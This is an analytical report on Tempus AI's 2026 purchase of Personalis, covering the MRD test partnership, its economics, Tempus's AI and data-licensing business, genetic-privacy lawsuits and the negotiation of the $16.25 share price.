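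## Why buy a company whose test Tempus already sold?

By July 2026, Tempus had been selling NeXT Personal Dx for more than two and a half years. It collected a fee, while Personalis ran the laboratory and took the loss whenever an insurer refused to pay. This arrangement favored Tempus, but probably not for long. If insurers began paying for most tests, the profit would go to Personalis, and a rival of Tempus could buy Personalis and control the test.

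### The 2023 agreement

Personalis launched the test in October 2023 and signed the commercialization agreement with Tempus the next month. According to the companies' announcement, Tempus would add the test to its menu, promote it to cancer doctors, take their orders and deliver the results. Personalis would receive the samples, run the tests, bill insurers and try to persuade them to cover the test.

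Tempus promised Personalis up to $12 million for clinical studies, payable as Personalis met milestones. Personalis agreed to pay Tempus fair market value for its services. Laboratories often set fees this way because US law restricts what they can pay anyone who brings them patients insured by Medicare. A market-rate fee for real work is generally legal, but a share of what Medicare pays for each patient could count as a kickback.

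Personalis therefore owed Tempus the same fee even if an insurer refused to pay and Personalis received nothing for the test.

The companies agreed to work together exclusively on tumor-informed MRD tests for lung cancer, and to do the same for breast cancer and immunotherapy monitoring once Personalis had validated the test for those uses. Personalis could still sell the test itself, but it couldn't give the same role to another large testing company.

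They expected to test "up to tens of thousands of new patients" over three years. In April 2026, with seven months of that period left, Personalis reported results from 10,000 patients, so the test had probably spread more slowly than they had hoped.

Two other terms became important later. The standstill barred Tempus from making any takeover proposal that either company would have to disclose publicly, unless Personalis's board approved it first. Personalis also had to notify Tempus if it put itself up for sale or decided to negotiate with another buyer, according to Tempus's registration statement. Tempus had no board seat or other formal control over Personalis.

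The companies expanded the agreement five times in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, they added sales to drug companies for use in research, according to MedCity News' *Tempus AI Strikes $1.5B Deal to Buy Personalis*. In July 2025, they added colorectal cancer and extended the exclusivity period.

### A $36 million stake worth $207 million

In the 2023 agreement, Personalis gave Tempus warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price. They covered 9.2 million shares at an average of $2.00. Personalis shares closed at $1.65 that day, so the warrants would be worth using only if the price rose.

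By August 15, 2024, Personalis's shares had reached $5.07. Tempus exercised all its warrants and bought another 3.5 million new shares at that day's closing price, according to *Personalis Announces Expanded Collaboration With Tempus AI* (2024) by Cooley, Personalis's law firm. The table compares what Tempus paid with what the shares were worth at the 2026 merger price.

| Purchase | Shares | Average price | Cost | Value at $16.25 |
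|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants | 9,218,800 | $2.00 | $18.4 million | $149.8 million |
| New shares | 3,500,000 | $5.07 | $17.7 million | $56.9 million |
| Total | 12,718,800 | $2.84 | $36.2 million | $206.7 million |

The stake was worth 5.7 times what Tempus had paid for it. Tempus didn't receive its gain of about $170 million as cash, but it had fewer shares left to buy. MedCity News puts the value of the whole company at $1.7 billion, which falls to $1.5 billion without the shares Tempus already owned.

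Tempus owned 19.3% of Personalis in August 2024. Its share shrank as Personalis sold new stock to Merck and others. In September 2025, at Tempus's request, Personalis relaxed their standstill agreement so that Tempus could buy shares on the open market until it owned 19.99%.

Tempus seems to have made little or no use of this permission. When the companies signed the merger agreement, Tempus and Merck together owned about 25% of Personalis, and Merck's stake was about 13%. That leaves about 12% for Tempus, which matches the 12.7 million shares it had bought by August 2024.

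Tempus would have needed about 9 million more shares to reach the limit. At around $10 a share, the price in mid-January 2026, they would have cost about $56 million less than at $16.25. The real saving would have been smaller, because buying so many shares would have pushed up the price. From February 2026, Tempus was also receiving confidential information about Personalis, which would have made trading the shares legally risky.

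Every test that Tempus's salespeople sold helped make Personalis look like a growing business, but Tempus owned only 12% of the company, so 88% of any rise in the share price went to other shareholders. Selling more tests also increased the price Tempus would have to pay for Personalis.

### Two companies that needed each other

Lefkofsky told investors on a July earnings call (Tempus, 2026) that Tempus sold about 6,500 of the tests in the first quarter of 2026 and about 9,000 in the second. That raised Tempus's share of all the tests Personalis delivered from about 83% to 87%. Tests from other sources stayed at roughly 1,300 to 1,400 a quarter, so almost all the growth came through Tempus.

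That left Personalis in a weak position. Its directors repeatedly worried that looking for other buyers would damage the relationship with Tempus. Without Tempus, Personalis would have had to build its own sales force and offer doctors a wider range of tests. Its managers' long-range plan for staying independent assumed it would raise $525 million by selling new shares in 2026, 2027 and 2029. That is about two and a half times the cash it had in June 2026, and existing shareholders would have owned a smaller part of the company.

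Tempus had much less money at stake. The $3.8 million that Personalis paid it in the second quarter of 2026 equaled about 1.3% of its Diagnostics revenue. But the test mattered more to Tempus's growth than to its revenue. Tempus reported that its total number of cancer tests rose 31% over the year, while the number used for choosing a drug rose about 22%. MRD testing accounts for the difference, and NeXT Personal Dx probably made up most of it.

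If Tempus lost NeXT Personal Dx, its salespeople would also have only xM to offer, which works for a single type of cancer.

On January 14, 2026, Lefkofsky met Christopher Hall, Personalis's chief executive, at a healthcare conference. They agreed that the arrangement probably couldn't last for either company. The companies would need to work more closely together, merge, or gradually rely on each other less.

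### Why the contract would have become a worse deal

On the July earnings call, Lefkofsky said the contract favored Tempus as long as insurers rarely paid, because Tempus earned a fee and didn't lose money on the tests. He expected that to reverse in 2027 as the average payment per test rose. Personalis would then earn the larger margin, and he thought Tempus would wish it had Personalis's side of the deal.

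Rough figures from Personalis's accounts show how this could happen. In the second quarter of 2026, Personalis received an average of $245 per test and paid Tempus about $420 for each test that Tempus sold. Laboratory costs were perhaps $460 for each additional test. The table keeps those two costs fixed and changes the average payment Personalis receives. The $1,200 row is roughly what Natera receives per test.

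| Average payment per test | Tempus's fee | Left for Personalis | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $245 | $420 | –$635 | –$215 |
| $880 | $420 | $0 | $420 |
| $1,200 | $420 | $320 | $740 |
| $2,000 | $420 | $1,120 | $1,540 |

These amounts exclude Tempus's selling costs, which are about the same whether or not it owns Personalis. The table also excludes Personalis's research and administrative costs and its income from drug companies.

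As the owner of Personalis, Tempus receives the total for both companies instead of the fee alone. At the average payment in the second quarter of 2026, $245 a test, this leaves Tempus $635 worse off on each test. It gains only if the average payment exceeds about $880, more than three times that level. So Tempus took on a loss in 2026, expecting a profit later.

The higher margin won't justify the price unless Tempus sells many more tests. At an average payment of $1,200, Tempus would gain $320 per test by owning Personalis. To earn a 10% annual return on $1.5 billion from that gain alone, it would need to sell about 470,000 tests a year. That is 11 times Personalis's rate in the second quarter of 2026 and more than half of Natera's recent volume. At an average payment of $2,000, it would need to sell about 134,000. The fee and the laboratory cost could change, but no plausible change would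 make the 2026 volume large enough to earn that return.

### What else could Tempus have done?

The cheapest choice was to keep the contract, which would have let Tempus continue earning fees without spending $1.5 billion or taking on Personalis's losses. Tempus could also have asked for better terms at renewal, but Personalis would have had little reason to agree once insurers were paying for most tests. The limits on payments for Medicare patients might also have made it hard to write a contract that gave Tempus a share of the profit.

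In July 2026, during the merger talks, Tempus's bankers asked for changes to the fees and stronger protection if another company bought Personalis. The Personalis board refused twice. It might still have agreed in an ordinary renewal. During the talks, the board was trying to encourage other bidders, and better terms for Tempus would have made Personalis less attractive to them.

Tempus could have developed its own tumor-informed test, but it would have had to sequence each tumor again, develop a way to build personal panels, and avoid infringing the patents of Natera and others. It already sequences tumors on a large scale, and in June 2026 it launched a whole-genome test for inherited conditions. But its main tumor test covers only 648 genes, far too little of the genome to supply the 1,800 mutations that Personalis tracks for many patients.

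Tempus would then have needed to persuade Medicare to pay for its own test. Personalis won its first Medicare coverage two years after launching its test. At the same pace, a Tempus test launched in late 2026 would not have been covered until late 2028, and by then many doctors would have chosen another supplier. The exclusivity terms might also have kept Tempus from selling its own tumor-informed test for lung and breast cancer while the contract lasted.

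Lefkofsky gave a related reason in his letter to investors. He wrote that Personalis had already invested more than $650 million, so Tempus could acquire a finished product without having paid for the years of losses. But Tempus did pay for them, because it gave Personalis's shareholders more than twice that amount. Tempus instead benefited by saving several years and not risking money on a test that might never win coverage.

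Buying Personalis in stages would have further limited Tempus's risk, because Tempus could have waited to see whether insurers were paying before it spent most of the money. In April 2026, Lefkofsky told Hall that Tempus was considering this, with a higher price at each stage. In May, Tempus's bankers suggested about $11 a share for the first stage.

The board rejected the idea both times, partly because it was complicated. It would also have been risky for the remaining shareholders, who would have owned part of a company whose largest shareholder was also the main seller of its test. Few other buyers would have wanted to bid for the rest.

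Tempus wrote on page 76 of the registration statement that it "did not give significant consideration" to other ways of structuring the deal because a full merger was the most direct. That is hard to reconcile with the account about 25 pages earlier, in which Tempus twice suggested buying Personalis in stages. Tempus may have meant only that it stopped considering other structures once the board had rejected them.

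Tempus could perhaps have bought the whole company more cheaply in 2024. That July, Personalis's bankers asked several companies, including Tempus, whether they were interested in a deal. Tempus preferred to buy a minority stake, and a month later it paid $5.07 a share. Personalis's board had just rejected $7.50 a share from another company, so it would have wanted more than that, but probably much less than $16.25.

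Tempus had good reasons to wait, though. Medicare didn't yet cover the test, and if Tempus had owned Personalis in 2025, it would have taken on the company's losses without knowing whether coverage would ever come.

### Tempus's reasons, compared with the contract

Tempus said in the registration statement that its main purpose was to expand its ability to monitor and diagnose MRD. It also said it wanted to support patients better and to benefit from Personalis's future earnings. Only the earnings clearly required owning the company. Under the contract, doctors could already order NeXT Personal Dx from Tempus and receive the results through it, so the merger did not give Tempus a new test to sell.

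Tempus also argued that Personalis would do better as a private company because it would no longer have to satisfy investors who focus on quarterly results. This argument is common when a private investment firm buys a listed company, but it is weaker here because Tempus is itself listed and reports every quarter. Personalis's losses will now appear in Tempus's results. The merger does save the cost of running a second listed company, including the cost of preparing separate financial reports, though Tempus did not say how much it expects to save.

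Tempus's argument about sales is stronger. Only about 10% of its salespeople sold the test in mid-2026. Lefkofsky said Tempus had gradually assigned more of them to the test as Medicare covered more uses, and that volumes would be "materially higher" once more of them could sell it. In principle, Tempus could have expanded that group under the contract.

Personalis may not have been able to afford for Tempus to sell many more of its tests. If Tempus had assigned its whole sales force to the test and sold ten times as many, the additional 81,000 tests would have cost Personalis about $51 million each quarter, at the second quarter's rates. Together with the spending Personalis already planned, that would have used up its cash in less than nine months. Tempus had $820.7 million in cash and securities at the end of June, so it can afford to lose money on tests for longer.

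That advantage matters only if Tempus expands before insurers pay for most tests. If it waits for coverage, as it has done so far, each new test will lose less money or make a profit, and an independent Personalis could have afforded to sell many of the same tests.

Tempus also bought Personalis for its research contracts. A 2024 agreement already let Tempus sell the test to drug companies, but Tempus now also receives the profit from work Personalis does for its own customers, mainly Merck and Moderna. Until December 2026, that profit went to Personalis's shareholders. Lefkofsky also expects to include the test's results in the data that Tempus licenses to drug companies.

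On the timing, Lefkofsky told investors that Personalis was "now entering that part of the cycle where their financials should improve dramatically", according to MedCity News. Revenue was growing and Medicare had begun to pay, but losses were larger in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

Wider coverage also made Personalis more expensive. Its shares closed at $5.50 on April 28, 2026, when Medicare had already agreed to cover two uses of the test. By early June, after Personalis announced coverage for two more, they were trading at around $12. Tempus had therefore waited for better evidence that the business would succeed, which other investors had also seen.

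Tempus also wanted to keep the test away from competitors, though it put less emphasis on this reason. At least one listed competitor of Personalis had been trying to buy the company since 2024. Tempus had obtained the right to advance notice of a sale in 2023, won further protection against a sale to one of its own competitors in August 2024, and asked for more in July 2026. Such rights might have delayed a rival or compensated Tempus for losing the test, but only a purchase could ensure that Tempus kept it.

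Together, the profit on future tests and the threat from rivals explain the purchase better than the reasons in the registration statement. They also explain why Tempus gave up an arrangement that was still profitable.

### Plans for the combined company

Personalis is now a wholly owned subsidiary of Tempus, according to secwatch.observer's *Personalis stockholders approve Tempus AI merger* (2026). Tempus has said it will have more of its salespeople sell the test over time, but not how many or when. It is also developing a new version of xM.

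Tempus has published no target for cost savings or additional sales from the merger. Quartr's *Tempus AI (TEM) M&A announcement summary* lists the benefits Tempus expected in July, such as higher test volumes and more useful data for drug companies, but gives no amounts. Tempus seems not to have added any when the deal closed on December 1. secwatch.observer's summary of its filing that day describes the purchase as an extension of the 2023 partnership and mentions no financial goals.

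The combined company won't save money by ending Personalis's payments to Tempus for selling its test, because Tempus loses the same amount in income. Savings would have to come from combining work that both companies do, such as administration, or from running the laboratories more cheaply.

The closest thing to a target came on the July call, when Lefkofsky said that Tempus's overall adjusted EBITDA and free cash flow would keep improving in 2027 even with Personalis included. Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other costs, such as stock pay. At the time, Tempus expected adjusted EBITDA of about $65 million for 2026, while Personalis expected a net loss of about $105 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that Personalis's losses could offset much of Tempus's adjusted profit.

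Tempus could still keep the promise even if the merger doesn't succeed. It expects to earn about $85 million more a year from 2027 from a higher price for its main tumor-sequencing test. That could offset most of Personalis's losses without any increase in MRD test sales or any savings from combining the companies. To judge the merger itself, investors will need to see how many MRD tests Tempus sells and how much insurers pay for each.

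## What does artificial intelligence have to do with the deal?

Tempus sells access to patient data and trains artificial intelligence models on them, and repeated MRD results could make those data more valuable. Tempus didn't need AI to sell NeXT Personal, though, and Personalis could already run the test without Tempus's AI.

People use "AI" for three different things in this deal.

| Technology | What goes in | What comes out | Use in 2026 |
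|---|---|---|---|
| Software in NeXT Personal | Sequencing data from one patient's tumor and blood | A positive or negative result and a ppm figure | Every test |
| Tempus's diagnostic algorithms | A tumor slide, a scan, a heart tracing or a DNA sequence | The likely presence of a mutation or disease | Doctors use some of them; revenue is small |
| Tempus's foundation model | Notes, images and sequences from many patients | A prediction of who will respond to a drug | AstraZeneca has the first version |

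### Software that reads one patient's sample

The software in NeXT Personal removes sequencing errors and calculates whether chance could explain the signal that remains. Personalis keeps some of its methods secret, and those may include machine learning, but the published methods are mostly conventional statistics. The software would work equally well without Tempus's patient database.

Tempus's own algorithms are closer to what most people mean by AI. Engineers train them on thousands of examples with known answers, from which they learn patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. Some analyze images of pathology slides, the thin slices of tumor that hospitals stain and examine under a microscope. Certain mutations change how cells look, so an algorithm can estimate from the image whether a tumor carries one.

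In October 2026, Tempus (2026) presented a study of this method in more than 60,000 cases of advanced non-small cell lung cancer. For each of 12 biomarkers, the algorithm detected more than 80% of the tumors that had it.

That may be good enough to decide whose tumor to sequence first, but not to replace sequencing, because the algorithm could miss almost one in five patients with a treatable mutation. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients have a mutation, and the algorithm detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would flag 16 patients with the mutation and 196 without it. A flag would be a reason to order sequencing quickly, but no doctor should choose a drug based on it.

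Tempus has several other products of this kind. Its FDA-cleared ECG-AF software looks for signs of a heart rhythm disorder in electrocardiograms. Tempus has also begun offering a prostate cancer test made by Artera, and it bought Paige, which makes software for reading pathology slides (Quartr, *Tempus AI (TEM) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, 2025).

Lefkofsky acknowledged in his second-quarter letter that these applications produce little revenue. Part of the problem is that insurers are used to paying for laboratory work, not for software that interprets it. The agency that runs Medicare has proposed a new payment category for such software, which could help. But none of these products detects MRD, so they don't explain the purchase of Personalis.

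### A model trained on millions of records

A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, and its users then adapt it to particular tasks. The models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. Tempus's model has the same basic design, called a transformer, but Tempus trained it on medical records.

Tempus trained the model on 2.5 million patient records with the names removed. The records contained more than 250 million pages of clinical notes, 450,000 digitized images and 500,000 DNA and RNA sequences. That is about 100 pages of notes per patient, but at most 20% of patients had a sequence and at most 18% had an image, so the training data for most patients was text alone.

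Tempus is working with the British drug maker AstraZeneca and a smaller company, Pathos AI, to develop cancer treatments, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Tempus delivered the first version of the model to AstraZeneca in the second quarter of 2026. As a demonstration, Tempus used the model to sort lung cancer patients with a mutation in the gene *EGFR* by how well they would respond to the standard first treatment. Tempus also used it to predict which patients had responded in several clinical trials, some of them blinded.

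Lefkofsky gave no accuracy figures in the letter. Without them, investors can't tell how much the model improves on a doctor who already knows the patient's mutation, stage and general health.

In May 2025, Spruce Point Capital, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), alleged that Tempus had overstated its AI capabilities. The shares fell 19.2% that day, according to Glancy, a law firm that was recruiting shareholders for a lawsuit. The lead investor in a lawsuit based on these allegations dropped it in November 2025 after concluding that he couldn't write a complaint that met the legal standard, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Tempus Investor Drops Lawsuit Levying Short Seller Accusations* (2025). Dropping the lawsuit didn't settle whether Spruce Point was right.

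Lefkofsky wrote that Tempus also adapts frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, for healthcare, and has built more than a thousand AI agents to work with them. Some of its software checks patients' records for care they should have had but didn't, and some matches patients with clinical trials. Competitors can use frontier models too, so Tempus's advantage depends largely on data they don't have.

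### Selling access to the data

Tempus gets part of its data from its own laboratories, where every tumor it sequences adds to the collection. It is also connected to about 7,000 healthcare providers. By mid-2026, it had more than 50 million patient records and over 550 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

Few of those records are complete. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare AI Firm Sued Over Alleged Unlawful Disclosures of Genetic Data* (2026) reports that when Tempus claimed 45 million records, they included 8.5 million clinical records, 2 million medical images and 1 million records that matched a patient's clinical history with genetic data. Only about one record in 45 was therefore matched, and matched records are the most useful for teaching a model how a mutation affects a patient's treatment.

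Drug companies search the collection through Lens, Tempus's platform for researchers. A company developing a lung cancer drug might look for patients who have a certain mutation and whose cancer grew despite an older drug. It could then license their records to study how long the older drug worked, or to decide which patients to enroll in its own trial.

Customers used to download Tempus's data to their own computers. More of them now pay to build AI models on Tempus's computers, where the data stay. This suits Tempus because it can charge for the computing as well as the data, and it has more control over both.

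Data and Applications had revenue of $93.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $72.8 million a year earlier. Data licensing and modeling, which Tempus calls Insights, grew by 36%, faster than the rest of Data and Applications. Total Data and Applications revenue had been higher in the last quarter of 2025, at $100.4 million. For that quarter, Tempus (2026) reported more than $1.1 billion of work still to come under signed contracts, and existing customers were spending 26% more than a year before.

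Tempus signed about $200 million of new data deals in the second quarter of 2026. The largest customers have multiyear contracts, which makes future revenue easier to predict. BioNTech signed one that quarter to build cancer models, and Merck, which was also Personalis's largest customer, signed one the quarter before.

Excluding stock pay, the data business has a gross margin of 71%, compared with 64% for the laboratories. The data margin was 74% a year earlier and fell largely because of the cost of computing for AstraZeneca's model.

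### What repeated blood tests add

A tumor sequence describes the cancer at one moment. To learn which treatments work, a model also needs data on what happened to past patients afterward. Scans and doctors' notes contain some of this, but scans may be months apart and notes can be vague. ctDNA readings are numbers on a single scale, and they can change within weeks.

Here is a hypothetical record for a man with advanced lung cancer, whose tumor was sequenced at the start.

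| Day | Event | ctDNA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts immunotherapy | 2,000 ppm |
| 42 | Blood test | 2,600 ppm |
| 84 | Blood test; scan shows growth | 5,200 ppm |
| 90 | Switches to chemotherapy | – |
| 132 | Blood test | 650 ppm |
| 174 | Blood test; scan shows shrinkage | 130 ppm |
| 400 | Blood test | 900 ppm |
| 450 | Scan shows growth | – |

During immunotherapy, his ctDNA rose to 2.6 times its starting level. After he switched to chemotherapy, it fell by 97.5%, then began to rise again before the second scan that showed growth. Software can turn this record into two labeled examples for this tumor, one in which immunotherapy failed and one in which chemotherapy worked for several months. The reading on day 42 pointed to the immunotherapy failure six weeks before a scan confirmed it.

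A model would look for features present on day 0 that tend to go with each label. Suppose 1,000 similar patients started immunotherapy, and 400 had a certain mutation. By day 42, ctDNA had fallen by at least half in 60 of those 400, and in 300 of the 600 without the mutation. For a new patient with the mutation, the model would predict a 15% chance of such a fall, compared with 50% for a patient without it. A large model can use thousands of features this way, including the appearance of the slide and the wording of the notes.

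These predictions can go wrong because doctors don't assign drugs at random. If they mostly give chemotherapy to stronger patients, a model may overestimate the drug's benefit because those patients were healthier to begin with. A drug company can use such a prediction to design a trial, but it would still need to run the trial to show that the drug works.

The labels can also be wrong. A model trained on the untreated patients in COBRA, the colon cancer trial that stopped early, could learn that cancer often clears without treatment, even though some of those patients probably had no cancer left. Long follow-up would correct many such errors, so records need later scans and survival data as well as ctDNA results.

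These records are still scarce. The 10,000 patients in Personalis's April 2026 data averaged about 2.5 readings each, so many must have had only one or two, too few to show a trend. Even if Tempus could use all 10,000 patients' records, they would equal 0.4% of the number it used to train the foundation model.

In his letter, Lefkofsky called using MRD results in Tempus's models a "potential addition." Before the merger, Tempus could already see the results of the tests it sold to doctors, because it delivered them. Owning Personalis should make it easier to combine those results with the underlying tumor sequences, and Tempus no longer has to negotiate with a separate company over their use.

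If MRD data raised all of Tempus's data revenue by 10%, a generous assumption for such a small collection, it would add roughly $37 million a year at the second quarter's rate, or $26 million after direct costs. A 10% return on the $1.5 billion price would be $150 million a year. Data could therefore contribute to the return, but Tempus would still have to earn most of it from testing.

### Would a combined model predict relapse better?

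A model that combines ctDNA with other information would probably predict relapse better than ctDNA alone. In DYNAMIC-III, the size and spread of the tumor still helped predict relapse after a negative ctDNA test, and both are in the patient's medical records.

The larger TRACERx study of lung cancer shows that a better prediction would help most among patients who test negative soon after surgery, since about 15 of every 71 would relapse. Suppose a model that also used their slides and records could divide the 71 into a group of 36 with 12 relapses and a group of 35 with three. The risk would then be 33% in the first group and 9% in the second, instead of 21% for everyone. Doctors might offer further treatment only to the first group.

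Adding other information to a blood result doesn't always help. In PREDICT-DNA, patients without ctDNA did very well whatever the pathologist found, so the pathologist's finding would have added little to their blood result.

These trials didn't test an AI model, and the gain in the TRACERx example is hypothetical. A fair test would compare the full model's predictions with those from ctDNA alone and with those from ctDNA plus a few standard facts such as stage, in the same patients and at hospitals that supplied no training data. The second comparison matters most, because a doctor can look up a patient's stage without buying anything from Tempus. Lefkofsky's letter included no such result for the foundation model.

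### Did the patients agree?

Once companies de-identify medical records, federal law lets them license the data without asking the patients. The main privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), allows two ways to de-identify data. A company can remove 18 kinds of identifying detail, including names, most of the address and all dates more exact than the year. Or it can have an expert determine that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small.

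Removing the dates would make a series of ctDNA readings almost useless, because nobody could tell whether the level fell before or after the patient started a drug. A company that needs the timing can choose the expert method and replace the dates with intervals, as in the record above. HIPAA also permits "limited data sets", which keep the dates but may be shared only for research and a few other purposes, under a contract that bars the recipient from identifying the patients.

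Genetic data are hard to make anonymous. Apart from identical twins, no two people have the same genome, and researchers have identified donors of supposedly anonymous genomes by comparing the genomes with public genealogy databases. Even after a company removes the name from a genome, someone with another sample of that person's DNA, or perhaps a relative's, may be able to work out whose it is.

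That problem is at the center of several lawsuits over Tempus's February 2025 purchase of Ambry, the hereditary testing company. *Two lawsuits vs. Tempus raise questions about privacy of germline data* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that two were filed within days of each other in February 2026. The plaintiffs had taken Ambry's tests, mostly to learn about their inherited risk of disease. They claim that Tempus obtained their results without written consent, trained AI models on them and passed them to drug companies. In one case, *Nash v. Tempus AI, Inc.*, the plaintiffs include a child.

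Another complaint, *Barone et al v. Tempus AI Inc. et al* (2026), filed on March 30, alleges that the two companies falsely claim in public that they disclose only de-identified genetic information. It also argues that they can't rely on the exemptions in Illinois's genetic privacy law for de-identified information and limited data sets.

A federal court in Chicago combined the cases in April 2026. That month, Fisher Phillips' *AI Company's Acquisition of Genetic Testing Firm Sparks Landmark Privacy Lawsuit* (2026) listed seven named plaintiffs from seven states, including Illinois, California and New York. The combined complaint made 21 claims, including negligence, breach of contract and violations of state privacy laws. The plaintiffs want damages and an order barring Tempus from sharing genetic data without notice and written consent. They amended the complaint on August 24, according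 to *Ambry Genetics Data Privacy Lawsuit (Tempus AI Lawsuit)* (2026), a page where their law firm, Gibbs Mura, also seeks clients in five more states.

The most important of the state laws is the Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act, which restricts the disclosure of genetic test results without written consent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) identifies two main questions in the case, whether a buyer may use the acquired company's genetic data without asking the patients again and whether anyone can truly de-identify genetic data. If no one can, Tempus loses its simplest defense, that the records it shares no longer identify anyone.

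The plaintiffs allege that the purchase agreement provided for the transfer of patient data and stated that this required neither patients' consent nor further notice to them. Proskauer's *Recent Class Actions Expose Data Privacy Risk in Acquisitions in Healthcare* (2026) describes that claim and a similar lawsuit over Labcorp's purchase of the genetic testing company Invitae. Rivals that buy laboratories for their data therefore face the same legal problem as Tempus.

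The plaintiffs also allege that Tempus disclosed their data in deals worth $1.1 billion. At the end of 2025, the work remaining under all of Tempus's signed data contracts was worth about the same amount. If the two figures are the same, the $1.1 billion covers a great deal of data that never came from Ambry and greatly overstates what Tempus earned from these patients.

The Illinois law allows damages of $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional or reckless one. If a court found one violation for each of 10,000 Illinois patients, Tempus could owe between $25 million and $150 million, not counting any claims from other states.

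Tempus's general position is that it shares only de-identified data. Before buying Ambry, it also told a California agency in its *Material Change Notice* (2024) that it complied with HIPAA and other privacy laws. Complying with HIPAA wouldn't necessarily protect Tempus, because states can set stricter rules. Crowell & Moring's *Genetic Data and Artificial Intelligence Training Following Acquisitions* reports that more states are doing so, most recently Utah and South Dakota.

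The outcome also matters for Personalis's data. To build a panel, Personalis sequences the whole genome of the patient's healthy blood cells, so it has the same kind of identifying information as Ambry, and more of it for each person. If the plaintiffs win, Tempus may need patients' written consent before using those genomes in its models.

The ctDNA readings are less of a risk because a list of ppm figures and treatment intervals reveals little about who someone is. Tempus could license the readings without the genome, but drug companies would pay less for them because they want to know which mutations go with which response.

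## How was the price negotiated?

In April 2026, Tempus suggested paying about $9 per Personalis share. By July 19, it was offering $16.25. Meanwhile, a rival bidder talked of paying up to $20.75, then said it wouldn't go above $17.00. The Personalis board accepted Tempus's lower price because it thought Tempus was far more likely to complete the purchase.

The fullest account of the talks is in Tempus's registration statement, where the two other possible buyers appear only as Party A and Party B. Both were listed companies that competed with Personalis. The account was written for shareholders about to vote on the merger, so it is also a case for the deal, and it doesn't include Party A's or Party B's version of events.

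The table lists the main prices and two purchases of minority stakes. Most of the share prices come from the registration statement. The July 13 price is from Lincoln (2026), in *Personalis (NASDAQ:PSNL) Shares Up 13.1%*, and the July 17 price follows from the 5.59% premium in Inside Arbitrage's *Tempus AI To Acquire Personalis for $1.5 Billion* (2026).

| Date | Buyer | Price per Personalis share | Market price of a Personalis share |
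|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | Party A | $3.75 in stock | – |
| May 23, 2024 | Party A | $4.50 in stock, plus a possible later payment | – |
| June 5, 2024 | Party A | $7.00 in stock | – |
| June 11, 2024 | Party A | $7.50 in stock | – |
| Early July 2024 | Party B | $3.25 in cash, plus up to $1.00 later | – |
| August 2024 | Tempus (minority stake) | $5.07 | $5.07 |
| December 2024 | Merck (minority stake) | $3.56 | $3.56 (day before) |
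| April 23, 2026 | Tempus | about $9.00 | $5.50 (April 28) |
| May 27, 2026 | Tempus | about $11.00 | about $9 |
| June 17, 2026 | Party A | about $12.82 in stock | about $12 (June 5) |
| June 18, 2026 | Tempus | $11.50, plus $2.25 later on a condition | about $12 (June 5) |
| June 22, 2026 | Tempus | $15.00 | – |
| June 30, 2026 | Party A | $16.23 in stock | – |
| July 10, 2026 | Party A | $18.00 to $20.75 in stock | $14.07 |
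| July 13, 2026 | Tempus | $16.25 | about $15.91 |
| July 16, 2026 | Party A | no more than $17.00 in stock | $14.68 |
| July 19, 2026 | Tempus (formal offer) | $16.25 | about $15.39 (July 17) |

### The offers Personalis refused in 2024

Party A made four offers. The first, in early May 2024, was $3.75 a share, payable in its own stock. The last, on June 11, was $7.50, which its chief executive called best and final. One offer included a contingent value right, a promise to pay more later if the company meets an agreed condition. Personalis's board rejected all four as too low.

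Later that month, someone tried to buy shares from Lightspeed Venture Partners, an investment firm that owned 15.7% of Personalis. Lightspeed didn't want to sell, and warned the board that the buyer might try to take control by purchasing shares on the open market, without paying the extra amount buyers normally pay for a whole company. Personalis thought the buyer was probably Party A but couldn't confirm it. Lightspeed was also unhappy with the status quo and raised the idea of taking Personalis private, but it never made an offer.

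The board wanted to know who else might be interested, so in July Personalis's managers and bankers approached other companies, taking care not to suggest that it was for sale. Party B offered $3.25 in cash plus up to $1.00 if Personalis met certain targets, which was less than Party A's second offer, and refused to go higher. Of the seven companies that Personalis contacted over the rest of the month, only Tempus wanted a deal, and it preferred to buy a minority stake, which it did in August.

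Merck also called in July to ask how it could help Personalis. Christopher Hall, Personalis's chief executive, suggested an investment, and on December 19 Merck agreed to pay about $50 million for 16.5% of the company. Merck paid $3.56 a share, which included no premium. According to RTTNews' *personalis stock up over 330 in six months* (2024), the shares rose 47.7% to $5.26 that day, so they had also closed at $3.56 the day before. At the 2026 merger price, Merck's shares were worth about $228 million.

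Merck's contract also gave it the right to be told about any sale of Personalis and to take part. Tempus already had a right to be told, so by the end of 2024 Personalis couldn't put itself up for sale without informing its two most important business partners.

At times, turning down $7.50 looked like a mistake. Merck paid less than half that per share in December 2024. The market price had climbed to about $10 by mid-January 2026 but was back down to $5.50 in late April. The final price of $16.25 was more than twice Party A's best offer of 2024. But Party A was offering stock, whose value may have changed since then, so nobody can work out how Personalis shareholders would have done under that offer without knowing which company Party A was.

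### Prices that were not offers

Lefkofsky approached Hall about a deal in late November 2025. He named no price, and the Personalis board took no action. After the two men met again in January, Tempus hired the investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose bankers asked Personalis what price it might accept.

The directors refused because Personalis's shares had fallen from about $10 in mid-January to about $8 by February 6, and they didn't want the bargaining to start from the lower figure. Personalis's own banks, Centerview Partners and TD Cowen, told Morgan Stanley that the company would discuss only a price well above January's.

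Tempus couldn't simply respond with a bid, because the standstill required permission from Personalis's board for any proposal that would have to be disclosed. Without permission, Tempus could only talk privately to the board and top managers. Under US securities rules, an investor that owns more than 5% of a listed company and may try to influence it has to publish its plans and update them when they change. Tempus owned about 12% of Personalis, so a formal bid would probably have required a public filing, and the market would have learned that Personalis might be sold.

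Morgan Stanley therefore passed on "indicative values", prices Tempus thought a deal could support. It usually added that Tempus would not prepare an actual proposal unless the board approved.

This arrangement let the Personalis board withhold its permission until the price was high enough, which it did until July 18. It also let the board put off telling Merck, because the board judged that exploratory talks didn't trigger the duty to notify anyone. The drawback for Personalis was that an indicative value didn't commit Tempus to anything.

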